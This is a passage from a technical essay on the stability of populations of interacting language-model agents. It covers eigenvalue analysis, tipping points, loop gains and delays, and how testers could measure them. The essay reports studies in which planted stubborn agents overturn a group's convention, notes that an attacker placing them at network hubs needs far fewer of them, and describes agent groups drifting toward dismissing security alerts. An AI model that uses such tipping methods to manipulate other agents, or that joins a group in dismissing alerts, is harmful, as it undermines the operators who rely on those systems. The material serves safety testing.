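A negative eigenvalue also doesn't show that a consensus is stable unless the consensus is a steady state. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the stored probabilities and started some Llama groups in full agreement on "short". The eigenvalue at that consensus is −0.07, yet the groups switched to "tall" without being perturbed. Agents that remembered only "short" must therefore occasionally choose something else, because otherwise the groups could not have changed.

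Such slips can remove a steady state. Suppose that the share $z$ of deviating agents follows $dz/dt = e - 0.07z + z^2$, where $e$ is the rate of slips. The last term represents deviating agents reinforcing one another, and its strength is invented. Without slips, $z=0$ is stable, with an eigenvalue of −0.07. If $e$ exceeds about 0.0012, the right-hand side is always positive and $z$ keeps growing. If the eigenvalue were −0.6, a steady state would exist for slip rates up to 0.09.

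### Why this is not a Turing instability

Flint and colleagues describe the game as a reaction-diffusion process, with each memory state as a chemical and each meeting as a reaction. But every agent is equally likely to meet every other, so the game has no separate places for anything to diffuse between and can't meet Turing's conditions.

Passaro and colleagues put the agents on networks, where each meets only its neighbours, and give the equations for this case. In these equations, a consensus still can't undergo a Turing instability, at least when every agent has the same number of neighbours. With a one-round memory, a pattern of deviations grows at the rate $r+\lambda s-1$, where $\lambda$ is defined as in Nagaraj's model and is 1 if all agents deviate alike. The uniform pattern therefore grows fastest, whereas in a Turing instability the uniform pattern fades while another one grows.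 A longer memory doesn't change this, because near consensus an odd word can only lead to more odd words, and nothing acts as the inhibitor.

A uniform group can also split without diffusion. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) derives thresholds at which a uniform population of agents starts to divide into roles, again by linearising an equation for the average behaviour of a large population.

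The network equations have their own weakness. They treat neighbours' memories as independent, so they leave out the local agreement that agents can build up when they keep meeting the same partners. Large, fully mixed Llama groups never agreed on "old" or "young". When Passaro and colleagues gave each agent four fixed neighbours, every run reached consensus, even with 100,000 agents. No run did when they reshuffled the neighbours before each meeting.

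*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) examines a related shortcut, which replaces a group with its average. This predicts the next average correctly if every agent sees the same average, even if the agents respond nonlinearly. But if agents see different samples of the group and respond nonlinearly, the prediction has an error that adding more agents doesn't remove.

### Large pushes and critical mass

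When both words are stable, a large enough push can move a group from one to the other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, worked out where the boundary lies for a simpler task. Each agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions and chose one of two opposing opinions for itself. Let $m$ be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first was close to

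$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority and $h$ is their bias. The group has a steady state wherever $m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$.

With $\beta=2$ and a slight bias of $h=0.1$, the population has two stable steady states. Nearly everyone is on the favoured side in one (eigenvalue −0.89) and on the disfavoured side in the other (eigenvalue −0.73). Both look safe in a linear stability analysis, but the group ends up in the disfavoured state if more than about 60% of the agents start with the disfavoured opinion. At this value of $\beta$, that state disappears only when the bias exceeds about 0.27.

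This calculation gave two stable states for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, and for about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by planting agents that never changed their opinion. In one test, 35 planted agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept the new opinion after the planted agents left. For a pair of opinions with only one stable state, even 225 planted agents had no lasting effect.

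The smallest share of planted agents that can overturn a convention is its *critical mass*. Passaro and colleagues measured it for the naming game in simulated groups of 10,000. They planted agents that always chose the other word and looked for the share that turned the group in at least half of 200 runs. Medians over the word pairs were:

| Model | Preferred word, fully mixed | Preferred word, four neighbours each | Other word, fully mixed | Other word, four neighbours each |
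|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

(The preferred word is the one that fully mixed groups choose by themselves. The medians leave out the cases in which the convention collapsed without a push.)

Llama's tiny figures for the other word are consistent with the eigenvalues, because most of those consensuses are unstable. Among stable consensuses, eigenvalues predict critical mass poorly. The median eigenvalue is about −0.64 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for QwQ-32B, so GPT-4o groups typically recover faster from small deviations, yet fewer planted agents can overturn their consensus.

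Where the planted agents sit in the network matters even more than how many there are. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the planted agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. An operator who measured 16% with randomly placed agents would greatly overestimate the group's resistance to an attacker who could choose where to plant them.

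This limit is a reason to test whole deployments, where testers can plant agents and count how many it takes to tip the population. But calculation can also work if it uses the whole response curve instead of its slope at the steady state. The tipping points that De Marzo and colleagues calculated from their fitted curves agreed well with the ones they observed. Certifying parts by their gain can also address the limit, because the bound has to hold for disturbances of every size, and a second steady state can't exist if the loop gain is below one everywhere.

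### Growth before recovery

A stable system can amplify a disturbance many times before it settles. Suppose that $y$ is one agent's error and $x$ is the reaction of a second agent, which watches the first without influencing it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 10y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y.$$

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so the system is stable. After a unit push in $y$,

$$y = e^{-2t}, \qquad x = 10\,(e^{-t}-e^{-2t}).$$

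The reaction $x$ rises from zero to 2.5 at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, then fades. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would raise the peak to 250 without changing either eigenvalue, because the eigenvalues depend only on how fast each agent corrects itself.

The naming game can also behave this way. With one-round memory and $r=s=0.4$, the eigenvalue is −0.2. If we add a few newcomers that remember only the odd word and always choose it in their first round, the number of agents with the odd word in memory rises to about 1.5 times the number of newcomers before it declines.

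Temporary growth is more dangerous when the system has a second stable state. Suppose the second agent tips into a different state once $x$ passes 2. A tester pushing $x$ directly has to move it by 2 to cause this, but a push of only 0.8 in $y$ has the same effect. The two limits therefore can't be checked separately, because the size of push a system can withstand depends on where the push enters.

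For safety, the peak may matter more than the eventual recovery, since an agent that has placed a huge order can't always cancel it. The supply-chain experiments produced amplified orders of this kind without a runaway loop. The sceptic could reasonably say that Turing's theorem is the wrong tool here, since it concerns endless growth in the linear equations. Testers who measure gains would notice the problem, however. The Jacobian also contains this information, and testers lose it only if they reduce the whole table to its largest eigenvalue.

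### Steady states that move

The probabilities in Flint and colleagues' tables never change, because the agents have fixed models and remember only five rounds. Agents that learn, keep long-term notes or receive model updates can change their responses while they run, which moves the steady state.

If the steady state moves slowly, a stable group follows it. When the steady state moves at speed $v$ and the group returns to it at rate $\alpha$, the group trails it by $v/\alpha$. Every eigenvalue can stay negative while the group travels from an acceptable condition to an unacceptable one. No disturbance grows along the way, and a tester who nudges the group at any point will see it recover.

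Changing the model can have a more abrupt effect. At consensus on "White" rather than "African", the eigenvalue is −0.616 for GPT-4o and +0.433 for Llama. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama would therefore make a stable convention unstable, even with the same instructions and number of agents.

The number of agents can also move the steady state. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) used the same kind of response curve without a bias, and found that for most models $\beta$ falls as the group grows. About 93% of the agents end up on the same side at $\beta=1.5$ and 75% at $\beta=1.1$, while the group stays evenly split at $\beta=1$ or below. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents became practically unable to reach full agreement beyond about 30 members, and GPT-4o groups beyond about 80.

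Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, followed a moving steady state in a more realistic task. Twelve agents, running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and gained points for matching their partner. From the logs of ordinary running, Magistrali and Shani measured $g(d)$, the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when $d$ of the last five partners it remembers did so. If $k$ of the twelve agents always dismiss the alert and the others do so at a rate $m$, an agent sees a dismissal with probability

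$$\phi = \frac{(12-k)\,m + k}{12}.$$

Averaging $g$ over the resulting memories gives a new dismissal rate, and the steady state is the value of $m$ for which this new rate equals $m$.

Before planting any agents, Magistrali and Shani predicted dismissal rates of 0.599, 0.654 and 0.680 for two, four and five planted agents, and they then observed 0.606, 0.658 and 0.685. The range is narrow, and they point out that guessing 0.65 every time would also have met their target of an error within 0.05. When they removed or replaced the planted agents, the average returned towards its earlier level. The pressure from those agents had moved the group's only steady state rather than pushing the group into another one.

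The calculated loop gain was at most 0.904, although the uncertainty range extends above one. A gain just below one is stable but makes the steady state very sensitive, because a small constant change in the agents' responses is multiplied by up to $1/(1-0.904)$, or about ten. This may help explain why two alerts that single agents dismissed at nearly the same rate, 0.39 and 0.34, ended up 0.28 apart in groups, but it doesn't explain why their order reversed.

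For the alert that Magistrali and Shani used in their forecasts, tests of a single agent with made-up memories overestimated the group's ordinary dismissal rate by 0.18, whereas the three forecasts from the group's own logs were within 0.01. With an explicit rule against dismissing the alert, single-agent tests did predict the group closely. A per-agent evaluation can therefore measure an agent's response and still give a wrong prediction for the group if it uses the wrong memories. The movement of steady states strengthens the sceptic's objection that agents may have no fixed condition to return to. The method can still be useful, since Magistrali and Shani predicted this movement, but a stability result applies only to the models, group size and pressures that the analysts assumed.

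### Newer models

The four models in Flint and colleagues' study were old by the end of 2026, and researchers have not yet published a similar table for the newest models. Two 2026 studies measured some of what such an analysis would need, with mixed results.

In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) measured how far an agent's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, moves when a neighbour's opinion changes by one point. This sensitivity, essentially one entry of a Jacobian, was 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that DeepSeek agents should agree most easily. But in discussions among six agents, Claude and GPT groups converged, while DeepSeek groups stayed divided.

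Yang then measured how an agent responds to several neighbours that argue in ordinary language, and this did predict the outcome. Across 16 models, groups whose agents responded more strongly tended to end with less disagreement (a correlation of −0.70). The reversed ranking is less certain, since across 15 models it could be due to chance ($p=0.07$). If it holds up, the agents may be responding to whether their neighbours agree with one another. A linear analysis can't represent this because it adds up the effects of separate neighbours, and neither can a certificate based on an agent's response to one partner at a time.

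Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, looked for a smooth response and found none. Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 agents each chose one of 16 positions. A reward drew them towards one position and a bonus for good behaviour towards another. The agents bunched together in all 72 runs. They all went to the bonus position when the bonus was larger than the highest reward, and gathered at or near the reward position when it was much smaller.

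When the bonus and the reward were of similar size, where a run ended depended on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a highest reward of 8.4, seven of eight otherwise identical runs ended near the reward and one ended almost exactly at the intended position. In a further test, Qian raised the bonus to 6.5, which did not help. Cutting the reward so that its highest value was 2.4 brought all eight runs to the intended position.

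Linear analysis works poorly for agents this decisive. A small nudge usually has no effect on them, so nearly every Jacobian entry that describes an influence between agents would be zero. The group would look extremely stable until a slightly larger change moved everyone at once. Qian tested one model in a small artificial economy, and agents with mixed instructions might respond more gradually. But if more capable models are also more decisive, the distance to the nearest switching point will matter more than the rate at which small disturbances fade.

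## What a test of the coupled system would have to measure

Most deployments are too complicated to build a complete table of responses, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game. But a tester can find the entries of the Jacobian by choosing a few numbers that describe the deployment, changing one of them slightly and measuring how the others change.

### Agents that share a service

Take again a group of agents that send a shared online service more requests when it is slow. Let $a_i$ be the excess of agent $i$'s activity over its normal level, and $s$ the excess load on the service. With time in minutes and invented numbers,

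$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = -a_i + 0.5\,s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -s + 0.1\sum_i a_i.$$

If a tester holds the load fixed, every agent is stable, with an eigenvalue of −1. When the load can vary, an extra unit of it makes each agent 0.5 units busier, and each agent adds a tenth of that back to the load, so the loop gain with $N$ agents is $0.05N$. The largest eigenvalue of the coupled system is $-1+\sqrt{0.05N}$, which reaches zero at 20 agents, so any larger group is unstable.

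| Agents | Loop gain | Largest eigenvalue | Recovery time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.776 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.500 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.293 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 0.75 | −0.134 | 7.5 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −0.025 | 39.5 |
| 21 | 1.05 | +0.025 | never recovers |

The recovery time is how long the slowest-fading disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. It equals one divided by that disturbance's eigenvalue, ignoring the sign.

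As the disturbance grows, all the agents get busier together instead of drifting apart, so this is not a Turing instability and supports only the general claim. In a real test, the pattern for the largest eigenvalue would show whether the agents were getting busier together or drifting apart.

### Choosing the quantities and finding the normal state

The tester has to be able to both read and change the chosen quantities, such as request rates, waiting times, prices and order sizes. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a serious objection to such measurements. A language model passes on text, and nobody can verify that its responses to text are smooth enough for the classical stability theorems to apply.

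Counting requests avoids this problem only in part, because two agents with the same request rate may have different notes in memory and respond differently to the next delay. The tester can look for such hidden differences by checking whether an agent's past activity helps predict its next move once its current activity is known. If it does, the list of quantities is incomplete.

The next step is to run the group undisturbed and find its normal level. If the level keeps drifting, there is no steady state to analyse. If the group settles at different levels from different starting points, each level needs its own analysis.

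Collecting enough independent readings can take a long time near the limit. Readings taken within one recovery time of each other are too similar to count as independent, and the equivalent of 100 independent readings takes roughly 200 recovery times. That is under seven hours with five agents and about five and a half days with 19.

### Nudging the environment

To measure an agent's response, the tester replaces the real service with a stand-in that shows whatever load the tester chooses. The tester holds the load 0.5 above normal, waits about five minutes for the agent to settle, and compares its activity with that of agents at normal load. In the example, activity rises by 0.25, so the response is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The tester holds the load fixed because otherwise the agents' extra requests would change it, and the measurement would mix one agent's response with the feedback of the whole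 group.

The tester should also record when the activity starts to rise and how quickly it levels off. If the agents corrected themselves twice as fast and reacted twice as strongly, the activity would level off at the same level and the group's limit would still be 20 agents, but its recovery times would be different.

When agents affect one another through messages, the tester can nudge the messages instead. *ValueFlow* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent saw the answers of five others, some of which the experimenters had pushed towards one extreme of a value. They scored how far the agent's own answer moved, for 56 values and five models, before studying whole groups.

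Recorded messages may work as well as live ones, as Li and colleagues found with GPT-2. In one demonstration, however, GPT-2 answered the same five prewritten questions differently when it received them in reverse order. A tester who replays logs should therefore keep the original sequence, and should also check the result on a model newer than GPT-2.

An agent's response can depend on how many contacts it has. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measured how often the small model Mistral 7B shared a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. If 2 of its 10 contacts had, it shared the post at most 1% of the time. If 20 of its 100 contacts had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of contacts is the same in both cases, so a single response curve based on that fraction would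 be wrong for at least one of the two agents.

The test also needs to check that doubling a small nudge doubles the response. If one nudge produces no change and a slightly larger one produces a huge change, the agent is switching between actions, and the measured ratio of response to nudge depends mostly on the size the tester chose. The Claude Opus 4.8 groups that Qian studied behaved this way.

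Qian ran a preliminary check, costing $8.76, to see whether the agents reacted to the reward and to the bonus at all. An earlier attempt with a smaller model would have failed this check. A stability test could begin with a similar check that uses nudges of several sizes, to show whether the rest of the procedure makes sense for the agent being tested.

### What the measurement costs

An agent's activity varies from run to run even when nothing changes. Suppose that this noise has a standard deviation of 1, and that the tester compares $n$ runs at the raised load with $n$ runs at normal load. The standard error of the response is

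$$\frac{\sqrt{2/n}}{0.5}.$$

To bring it down to 0.1, the tester needs 800 runs in each arm, or 1,600 in total. Halving the nudge quadruples the number of runs needed. A more efficient design compares runs with load 0.5 above normal to runs with load 0.5 below. This doubles the difference between the arms, so 200 runs in each are enough. The tester also needs a few runs at normal load to check that agents react equally in both directions.

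A standard error of 0.1 still leaves the limit uncertain. The limit in the example is 10 divided by the response, so responses of 0.4 and 0.6, one standard error either side of the estimate, give limits of 25 and about 17 agents. The 95% confidence interval is wider, from about 14 to 33. To know the limit to within about one agent, the tester would need a standard error of 0.025, which takes 12,800 runs in each arm of the original design.

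Qian's experiment took 43,074 model calls and cost $138.76, or about a third of a cent per call. At that price, 1,600 runs of one call each would cost about five dollars. But those calls averaged only about 440 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At the same average price per token, 1,600 runs of an agent that uses 200,000 tokens per task would cost about $2,400, and the more precise version about $38,000. A large company could easily afford this to measure one quantity for one agent, but it might hesitate to pay that much for every type of agent after every model update.

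The runs also have to cover different situations, because 800 runs with one prompt give a precise estimate only for that prompt. In Baumann and Starnini's experiment, when one of an agent's three contacts shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was about gun rights. It shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

### From the agents back to the environment

The other half of the loop is how the agents' output changes the environment. The tester can measure this without a language model by using a script to send the service a known number of extra requests. In the example, one extra unit of activity eventually raises the load by 0.1. After the script stops, the tester can work out the service's own recovery rate from how long the load takes to fade.

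This number can vary greatly with how busy the service is. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a request spends in the system is one divided by the spare capacity. The same small increase in requests therefore lengthens the delay 25 times as much at 90% of capacity as at 50%. Adding agents also uses up capacity, so the effect the tester measured with five agents may greatly understate the effect with 15. The script should repeat its measurement at the traffic expected from the full group.

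Agents may also respond more strongly under stress. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a mathematical model of financial agents that share no model, prompt or tool. In this model, the group still has a higher risk of extreme losses because its members react to each other, and do so more strongly when conditions are bad. Responses measured in calm conditions could therefore understate the loop gain under stress.

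The tester next needs to map which agents affect which others. With 20 agents there are 380 ordered pairs, and measuring each pair separately would take a lot of work. *Optimal Order of Multi-Agent and General Many-Body Systems* (2026) avoids this by modelling how agents interact with what they observe rather than with each other. If the agents share one service, the tester then needs only one number for how each agent responds to the service and one for how it affects the service. That makes 40 numbers, or two if the agents are identical.

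That shortcut fails if the agents also have other ways to influence one another. To look for them, the tester can hold the load fixed, make one agent busier and watch the rest. Any reaction must come through a channel that the map leaves out, such as a shared notes file. Even a weak extra channel can matter. In the financial model, letting agents contact one another freely could take the group past the threshold for a system-wide failure without any change in its shared technology.

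### Eigenvalues with error bars

The tester now has every entry of the Jacobian. For two agents and the service it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & -1 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are −1, −0.684 and −1.316. A larger group adds more rows of the same kind.

Each entry has a margin of error, so the eigenvalues do too. A simple method is to draw each entry many times from its range of plausible values, calculate the largest eigenvalue each time and count how often it is positive. If the response is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 and nothing else is uncertain, this method gives about a 5% chance that a group of 15 is unstable and about a 29% chance for a group of 18. An operator can act on these probabilities more easily than on a single eigenvalue of −0.05.

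With many separate entries, measurement error can look like instability. Suppose that 100 agents do not influence each other, and that a tester measures every possible influence with an independent standard error of 0.1. The errors alone produce eigenvalues of up to about 1, which is the standard error times the square root of the number of agents. That is enough to cancel a self-correction of −1, so a stable group would seem to be almost unstable. This is May's argument about large random ecosystems, with measurement errors in place of interactions between species. Modeling the shared environment directly keeps the number of entries small, which is a strong reason to do it.

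### Recovery time as a warning sign

The tester can check the prediction on small groups before relying on it for a large one. In the example, a group of five should recover in 2.0 minutes and a group of ten in 3.4 minutes. If they take much longer, the Jacobian is probably missing a channel or a delay.

An operator can also estimate the limit from recovery times, even without being able to inspect the agents. If the agents and the service each correct themselves at a rate of 1, the loop gain equals $(1-1/T)^2$, where $T$ is the recovery time. That gives 0.25 for five agents and 0.5 for ten. A straight line through these two points reaches 1 at 20 agents, which is the estimated limit.

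The slowing of recovery near a limit is called *critical slowing down*. It is a usable warning sign because it appears while the group is still stable, but most of the slowing occurs close to the limit. Recovery takes 7.5 minutes with 15 agents, 19.5 with 18 and 39.5 with 19. An operator who added five agents at a time would see recovery times of 2.0, 3.4 and 7.5 minutes with 5, 10 and 15 agents, and then no recovery at all with 20.

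The tester also has to choose the right disturbance. If they make one agent in a group of 19 busier, about 97% of that agent's excess fades on the ordinary timescale of one minute, because most of the disturbance is differences between agents. The remaining 3% fades slowly, and noise could easily hide it. If the tester raises the load instead, half of the disturbance fades slowly.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* derives a way to calculate loop gains from the size of a group's ordinary random fluctuations while it is still stable, so in principle the operator doesn't need to disturb the group. Random disturbances pile up in a group that recovers slowly, so its fluctuations grow as it nears the threshold. But they also grow if the surroundings become noisier, for example because customers behave more erratically. The operator can tell the two causes apart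 by deliberately nudging the group.

### Agents that differ

Suppose agents differ in how strongly they respond to the load and how much they affect it. If all of them get busier when the service is slow, each one adds its response times its effect to the loop gain, and the group is stable as long as the total is below one. Nine of the original agents contribute 0.45 in total, and three agents with a response of 1.5 contribute another 0.45. Adding a tenth original agent would raise the loop gain to 0.95, and the group would stay stable. Adding a fourth agent with a response of 1.5 instead would raise it to 1.05 and make the group unstable.

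A test would have to measure the response and effect of each agent together, because multiplying the average response by the average effect can give the wrong limit on the number of agents. If half of the agents have a response of 0.9 and an effect of 0.18, and the other half have a response of 0.1 and an effect of 0.02, the averages are 0.5 and 0.1, as in the original example. Those averages give a limit of 20 agents, but the true limit is 12 because the agents that react most also load the service most.

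Baumann and Starnini found a similar error in practice. When they averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts, their calculation underestimated how many initial sharers three of the four posts needed to spread widely. For the fourth post, on a sparse network, it overestimated the number. The size of the error depended on the post as well as the network, so there is no general way to correct it from the network alone.

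Some agents may hold back when the service is busy, so their contribution to the total loop gain is negative. They can offset the amplifying agents only if they act quickly enough. For example, if the amplifying agents react within six seconds and have a total loop gain of 2, while the restraining agents take ten minutes and have a total of −2, the gains sum to zero but the group is still unstable. For a mixed group like this, the tester has to calculate the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian.

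### Delays

Language-model agents take time to answer and often act only at intervals. Du and Chan treat a model's thinking time as an ordinary control delay, and a failed call as a lost signal that leaves the previous decision in force. If an agent checks the load every 10 minutes and takes one minute to decide, its current decision is based on a reading between 1 and 11 minutes old. After one failed call, the reading can be up to 21 minutes old.

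In the shared-service example, delay slows recovery but does not change the limit of 20 agents, because the extra requests still arrive, only later. If agents react to the load of five minutes ago, a group of ten takes about ten minutes to recover instead of 3.4. A group of 16 without delay recovers about as slowly, so a tester who ignored the delay would think the group of ten was much closer to its limit than it is.

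Delay is more dangerous for agents that hold back when the service is busy. If we change the response from +0.5 to −0.5, a group of any size is stable as long as the agents act at once. With a delay, they all hold back after the load has already fallen, then all return together:

| Agents that hold back | Longest delay at which the group is stable |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | any delay |
| 25 | 4.4 minutes |
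| 40 | 1.6 minutes |
| 100 | 28 seconds |

A longer delay never restores stability in this example, but it can in other systems. *Delayed Interactions in Active Agents* (Wang, Amann and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents with inertia, such as robots that have both a position and a speed. Some of these systems lose and regain stability several times as the delay grows, then lose it permanently once the delay is large enough.

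One case of their equation, with numbers chosen for illustration, is

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -0.2\,\frac{dx}{dt} - x(t) - 0.3\,x(t-\tau).$$

Here $x$ is the agent's distance from its target and $\tau$ is the delay. The agent is stable for delays below 0.75, unstable between 0.75 and 2.9, and stable again between 2.9 and 6.5. Two more stable ranges follow, and beyond about 17.9 the agent is always unstable. The delayed correction can strengthen or weaken the agent's oscillation depending on when it comes, like a push on a swing.

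Such an agent would pass tests at delays of 0.5 and 5, and the tests would miss the failure at 2. A pricing agent could have this kind of inertia if it adjusted how fast its price was changing rather than the price itself. Wang and colleagues' result is purely mathematical, and nobody seems to have looked for the effect in language-model agents.

Delay can also change which layout is best. Without delays, linking every unit to every other is the best way to keep identical oscillating units in step. *Generalized Master Stability of Heterogeneous Delay-Coupled Networks* (Barioni, Montanari and Motter, 2026) showed that with delays, uneven networks with one-way links can do better. An operator who chose a layout from a calculation without delays would have to check it again with delays included.

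### Repeating the test

If the model changes, testers have to measure the agents' responses again, but not the service. If the layout changes, they have to map it again. If they add agents, they only have to redo the calculation as long as the responses and effects stay the same, but both can depend on the size of the group.

Agents can also change how much they influence one another. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), agents decided how much to communicate with others while answering questions together. Agents assigned to explain answers gained more influence than agents assigned to check them, even when the checkers ran on a stronger model. Rewording a role description can therefore change which agents affect which others, even if the operator leaves the list of permitted connections unchanged.

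### What researchers have done with real agents

Baumann and Starnini's experiment is the most complete attempt so far to predict a group's behavior from that of its members. They asked the model 200 times about each combination of how many contacts an agent had and how many of those had shared a post, which gave a standard error of at most 0.035. They then used the answers to predict how posts would spread through networks of 1,000 agents. The predictions matched simulations with a language model at every node, including the fraction of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to reach half of the network.

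The conditions were favourable because the agents had no memory and each received the same kind of prompt in the group as in the individual test. The number of calls the method needs also grows quickly. Covering every possible count for agents with one to 20 contacts takes 210 combinations, or 42,000 calls for a single post.

In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) gave 100 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents different pieces of information and let them exchange answers. They fitted a rate equation to the first 150 exchanges, each of which updated one agent's answer, and used it to predict the share of agents with a correct answer. Over ten runs, the predicted and actual curves had an average correlation of 0.93. This shows that a short record can be enough to forecast a group's path. The experiment is weaker evidence about stability, because they did not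 disturb the group to see whether it returned to that path.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy predicted how communication would be divided between stronger and weaker models over 100 steps, with normalised errors of 10% to 13%. They also proved that the division settles at a single stable value if the feedback is weak enough. The observed settling is not strong evidence that the feedback was that weak, because they measured each type's share of all communication since the start. By the hundredth step, a new exchange could shift that share by at most one percentage point, whatever the agents did.

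A tutorial by Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, gives a condition that testers could check by measurement. Each agent's answer is wrong, uncertain or correct. Suppose that in each update an agent has a probability of at least $\epsilon$ of ending in each of these states, whichever state it was in before. Let $L$ measure how much these probabilities change when the rest of the group changes. If $L$ is below $3\epsilon$, the group has a single steady state and always returns to it. Roughly, each round of updates erases at least a fraction $3\epsilon$ of any difference between two possible histories of the group, and feedback restores at most a fraction $L$.

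Good agents would have trouble meeting this condition. An agent that switches from a correct answer to a wrong one only once in a thousand updates has an $\epsilon$ of at most 0.001, so $L$ would have to be below 0.003. A group of such agents may well be stable, but this theorem could not show it.

| Step | Done with real language-model agents? |
|---|---|
| Measure one agent's response | Yes, by Baumann and Starnini, Flint and colleagues and in *ValueFlow* |
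| Measure the delay of the response | Apparently not |
| Measure the effect on a shared environment and how fast it fades | Apparently not |
| Map who affects whom | Experimenters usually set the map; Zhang and Krishnamurthy recorded one that agents helped to form |
| Calculate eigenvalues | Yes, for the naming game |
| Add error bars | Partly; Magistrali and Shani gave a range for a loop gain |
| Predict how a group will behave | Yes, by Baumann and Starnini and Jain and colleagues, among others |
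| Compare predicted and observed recovery times | Apparently not |
| Repeat with another model | Yes, for the naming game |

The steps that nobody seems to have carried out mostly concern time and the shared environment. Anthropic's flooded job queue would be a good place to try them, because requests and waiting times are already numerical and one company controls both the agents and the queue. An experimenter could slow the queue by a fixed amount and count the requests that follow. This would determine whether the flood was a runaway loop and, if it was, how many agents the queue can handle.
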